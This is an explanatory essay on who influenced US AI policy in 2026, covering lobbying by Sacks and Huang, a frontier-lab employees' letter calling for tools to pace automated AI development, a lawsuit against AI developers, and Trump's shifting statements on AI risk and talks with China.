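On 21 May 2026, Trump scrapped an executive order on AI after David Sacks phoned him at the last minute. The industry thought the order too burdensome, according to a Politico report summarised in TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026). *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) credits a wider group than Sacks alone. Twelve days later, Trump signed a weaker order. Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that the planned 90-day review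 had been shortened after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in frontier AI and could help China catch up.

This is the year's best evidence of influence because it connects a named person to a particular decision and time. But the White House was divided over the order, so officials who talked to reporters may have wanted to blame Sacks. He also only delayed and weakened the order and did not stop it.

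The science council that Sacks co-chairs also includes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor Marc Andreessen. A White House spokesman told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts, and that his open communication with technology leaders has widened America's lead.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia may have had the most influence of any chief executive. On 14 September Trump phoned him during a live interview at a conference in Los Angeles and told the audience that robots would not take over the world. Experts think Trump gives more weight to Huang's opinion than to those of other technology chiefs who have courted him, according to The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026). Huang calls the risks of AI overblown. He may well believe this, but his company also sells chips to the developers that clause 4 would restrict.

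Supporters of a slower pace can get meetings too. Sam Altman met Trump on the sidelines of a Republican convention in Dallas in the week before that call, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). That weekend Altman wrote that the industry would need the government's help with international coordination, but Trump dismissed the whole subject the following Monday.

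### The employees' letter

Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July. They wrote that their companies may be close to automating AI research, that AI could then advance too quickly for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

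An early version of the letter's page listed 1,171 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 by early August. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter, so it was less of a staff revolt than it may have looked. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

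The signers asked for the means to slow down later rather than a slowdown now. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is one reason so many senior people signed. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps to suit the regulatory climate. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, thought it much too soft. In a response that Mowshowitz reprints, Soares wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, and that engineers with such doubts about a bridge would close it at once.

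The letter's careful wording helped attract signatures but did not control how others described it. By September, Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) were writing in the Wall Street Journal article *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that more than 1,000 researchers had endorsed a coordinated slowdown. The list of signers was also a political weakness, because nearly half of those who signed by the first evening worked at Anthropic, the developer that the administration trusted least. Mowshowitz quotes a count from that evening of 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google.

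In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an earlier and blunter letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, reported more than 50,000 signatures. Most signatories had no part in building AI, so politicians could dismiss the letter as outside opposition, which they could not do with the companies' chief scientists.

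### Unofficial talks between experts

American and Chinese experts also meet without representing their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In July 2025, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer based in Canada, and Andrew Yao, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, met in Shanghai for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They called on governments to agree on red lines for AI behaviour that outsiders could verify.

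In such meetings, people who advise officials can test an idea before either government has to defend it. Showing that the idea then reached a leader is much harder. Experts had talked about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in Lima, but the Pentagon had already adopted it as American policy in 2022.

Chinese experts sometimes have a more direct route. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen officials, held a study session on AI where Zheng Nanning, an engineering professor, gave the lecture. At the session, Xi called for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. But the Party chooses the lecturer and the subject, so the session may show what Xi already wanted to hear.

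### Draft agreements and briefings

MIRI drafted an international agreement to give officials something to work from. Scher (2025) presented an early version in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, at a research seminar in August 2025, and admitted that checking compliance with a ban on AI research was one of its weak points. That version set the monitoring threshold at a cluster of about eight H100 chips, and MIRI doubled the threshold in the version it published later that year.

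Some researchers doubt that outsiders' drafts will shape the text of a real treaty. Governments usually agree on a goal first and then negotiate the rules, as they did over several decades with nuclear weapons. The researchers are probably right, but a draft is still useful to an official who has heard that nobody knows what an AI agreement would contain.

Advocates also brief politicians, which takes time. ControlAI, a British non-profit, reported in May 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British politicians, few of whom had followed the subject closely. By December, more than 100 politicians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Those signatures are a measurable result, but the British government had still not introduced a bill. Signatures are easier to get from backbenchers than from ministers, because backbenchers don't have to carry out what they sign.

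### Congress and public opinion

After the employees published their letter, supporters urged Americans to email their representatives about it and offered text to copy. An aide probably tallies each email as support for AI regulation, whatever its exact wording. In mid-September, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and inactive on the subject.

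With chips, by contrast, lawmakers put restrictions into the defence bill without first persuading Trump. Nvidia had fought similar proposals, including a 2025 bill that would have let American customers buy advanced chips before Chinese ones. Congress left that measure out of that year's defence bill.

Opinion polls gave Trump a reason to be cautious about AI. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 74 per cent of Americans lacked trust in AI executives and only 34 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. Trump's approval rating was at a record low. Opponents of regulation spent heavily on the midterm elections, and Sacks approved an operation with more than $100 million to support Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules. Democrats won both houses anyway, but voters were also angry about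 prices, so the result is weak evidence of their views on AI.

### The November lawsuit

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

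The non-profits may first have to prove that they can sue. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, although the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to respond to a harmful practice. A judge might also hesitate to halt an industry under a general consumer statute. The executives' warnings are useful evidence that the danger is real, but the non-profits still have to show that developing a model is an unfair business practice.

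An injunction would not bind any Chinese developer. It could still affect a president indirectly, because the five companies would immediately ask Washington for help. They could lobby Congress to override the California law, or press the president to get China to accept the same limit.

### Religious and party figures

In May 2025 two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote an open letter to Trump about AI. Both had advised him, and Rodriguez had prayed at his first inauguration. They supported American leadership in AI but warned against racing to build machines that nobody could control, and they suggested an advisory council to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. By September 2026, technology investors held the seats on the president's science council.

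Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, also wants limits and signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. In January 2026 he called the contest among conservatives over AI "by far the most brutal fight in Washington" (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*). Neither he nor the pastors can point to a decision as clear as the one Sacks obtained in May. But they can make it respectable for Republicans to support regulation, which safety researchers cannot easily do.

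Who delivers a warning matters a great deal with this president. In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit and issued a widely shared warning about the end of the world. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley accused Coxon of coordinating with non-profits that Republicans consider hostile, which Coxon denied. The administration then attacked effective altruism for spreading "doom" (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and it has funded much AI safety work. Some people inside the AI companies now fear that any warning about catastrophe will sound like opposition to Trump.

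### Who took AI to the summits

Treasury Secretary Bessent is the official most clearly connected with AI at the 2026 summits. He announced the proposed protocol in May and the Shenzhen understanding in November. The September commitment followed a round of trade talks, but the two governments have not disclosed who proposed or drafted its AI passage.

Bessent's interest may have started with banks. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that a week before the Beijing summit, he wanted banks included in whatever the White House decided about Mythos. That would fit his emphasis in Beijing on keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors", since protecting banks from criminals is part of a treasury secretary's job. The newsletter also reported that Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, had suggested testing new models the way the government tests new drugs, and that the United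 States and China were weighing official talks on AI.

Other officials worked mainly on domestic policy. Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, coordinated the White House's AI work for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) suggests that Commerce Secretary Lutnick gained influence over AI policy as Sacks stepped back. Lutnick has since quarrelled about chips with Bessent, who speaks for the United States about AI cooperation with China but also wants to sell it fewer chips. Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department for being too soft on exports related to China, according to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026).

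Most of the known lobbying against limits concerned American rules and chip sales, not the wording of any agreement with China. The companies were also not united. Altman complained in June about the limits on GPT-5.6, and a month later OpenAI endorsed the employees' letter. A company can reasonably oppose a rule that delays its own product while supporting one that also slows its competitors.

### What Trump said from September to November

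Trump's statements are easiest to judge in order:

- On 13 September, the day after several AI company chiefs endorsed a coordinated slowdown, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "we can put up guardrails" but that "negative forces" were talking about things that wouldn't happen. He added that "whoever wins AI wins", Romoser and colleagues reported.
- On 14 September he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX". The only guardrail it needed, he wrote, was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as ABC News reported.
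- During Xi's visit later that month he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*. His government announced the AI dialogue with China on 25 September.
- At the end of September he and the AI companies signed an accord that relies on voluntary safeguards, testing run by the companies and outside reviews. Basu notes that it contains no new federal mandates.
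- On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first job was to reconcile fiercely divided factions in the Cabinet, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.
- In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).
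- On 19 November, at the APEC meeting, he accepted careful management of AI but opposed robust regulation.

Trump's tone softened between September and November, but he said nearly the same thing in both months on the main question of binding rules. He had already accepted guardrails in principle on 13 September, the day before he called the danger a hoax.

### What might explain the change in tone

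Advocacy is one possible explanation for Trump's softer remarks, since the letter, Coxon's warning and the company chiefs' appeal all came before them. But Trump first responded to the September appeals by attacking the people making them. If advocates changed his mind, they did it slowly or through somebody else. The September commitment with China also contains no promise to develop tools for pacing AI, which was the one thing the employees had asked for.

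The alarm over Mythos explains more of what the administration did. Within a month of Anthropic's April announcement, officials who had opposed regulation were considering checks on new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes this change to Mythos. The alarm preceded the employees' letter by more than three months. It explains the November remarks much less well, because Trump knew about Mythos when he called the risk a hoax.

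Officials had also met almost daily for months to discuss possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), which appeared three days after the "hoax" posts. The October task force could have come from those discussions, regardless of what Trump was posting on social media.

Polls could explain the timing of the softer tone, since the midterms were on 3 November, but they were already bad in September, when Trump was most dismissive. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argues that the AI boom suits Trump's instincts, with its race against China, rising stock market and enormous buildings. A president who sees the boom as his own achievement has a reason to resist bad polls about it for some time.

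Chinese requests best explain the talks. Xi had asked for shared rules, and Trump wanted good relations with him. On 16 November, the White House ordered the Commerce Department to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely. Hours later, as he left for Asia, Trump said he understood "both sides" and worried about "a blow-up with China", Waldvogel and colleagues reported. A president can agree to talk about AI to please another leader without worrying much about it. This would also explain why the talks and the "hoax" posts came less than two weeks apart.

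In the most likely account, Mythos worried the officials, their staff work gave Trump something to announce, and his diplomacy with Xi provided the occasion. Advocates may have made the subject harder to ignore. Dates alone can't establish any of this, because so much happened in the same ten weeks that one can find an event just before the remark to support almost any explanation. Outsiders can't see most private conversations, and both advocates and officials have reasons to exaggerate their own part. Better evidence would be a draft that matches the final text, or several participants who independently remember the same conversation.

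### "Treaty" or "international agreement"

AI safety researchers disagree about what to call the international deal they want. In an online discussion, one of them relayed a warning that national security experts dislike the word "treaty". To an American official, it can sound like a demand for 67 Senate votes, and someone who uses it loosely may seem unaware that there are other kinds of international agreement. On this view, advocates should say "international agreement" unless they specifically want a Senate vote.

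People familiar with MIRI's thinking replied that it had asked politically experienced advisers, who said that "agreement" was easier to get support for but sounded easier to abandon, and that "treaty" was probably closer to what MIRI wanted. MIRI used "treaty" in the draft that accompanies its leaders' book because the leaders wanted to describe what they thought would be enough to prevent a disaster. Its policy researchers have generally preferred "international agreement" for nearer-term steps. One participant added that MIRI had discussed the wording more than a dozen times with its main national security contact, who was not bothered by it.

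A third participant objected that "international agreement" could mislead officials in the other direction, because the term includes sole executive agreements. If a president tried to ban frontier AI through one of these, the companies would sue and probably win. The participant suggested that advocates learn the term "congressional-executive agreement" and use it when an official asks what they want.

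The evidence about how officials react is thin, consisting of a second-hand warning and one contact who was patient. The legal objection is stronger, because neither "treaty" nor "international agreement" mentions the law that clause 4 needs. Choosing the more respectable term therefore doesn't help much. An advocate could instead ask for "a binding agreement with China, approved and carried out by an act of Congress". This is clumsy, but an official can see from it which votes to look for. In public, where few people know about the two-thirds rule, "treaty" is fine.

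### Courting one leader

Critics of focusing on Trump argue that promises won from one leader end when that leader leaves office. Access through advisers can disappear even sooner. Wiles has left her post, Sacks has moved to an outside role, and Huang lost his job for part of November. Advocates who had spent the year on members of Congress would at least know people who will still be voting on AI in 2029.

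Advocates reply that Congress can write a law, but only the president can negotiate with Xi. Waiting for a more sympathetic president could take longer than people worried about AI think they have. A president known for opposing limits can also win over senators who would reject the same deal from someone else. Ronald Reagan had attacked arms control agreements for years before he signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the Senate approved 93 to 5 in 1988.

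Reagan's example supports the reply only because he took the treaty to the Senate. Advocates who get a meeting with Trump would do well to ask him for a bill as well as a promise, and to spend at least as much time with the incoming Democratic majorities in Congress as they spend on him.
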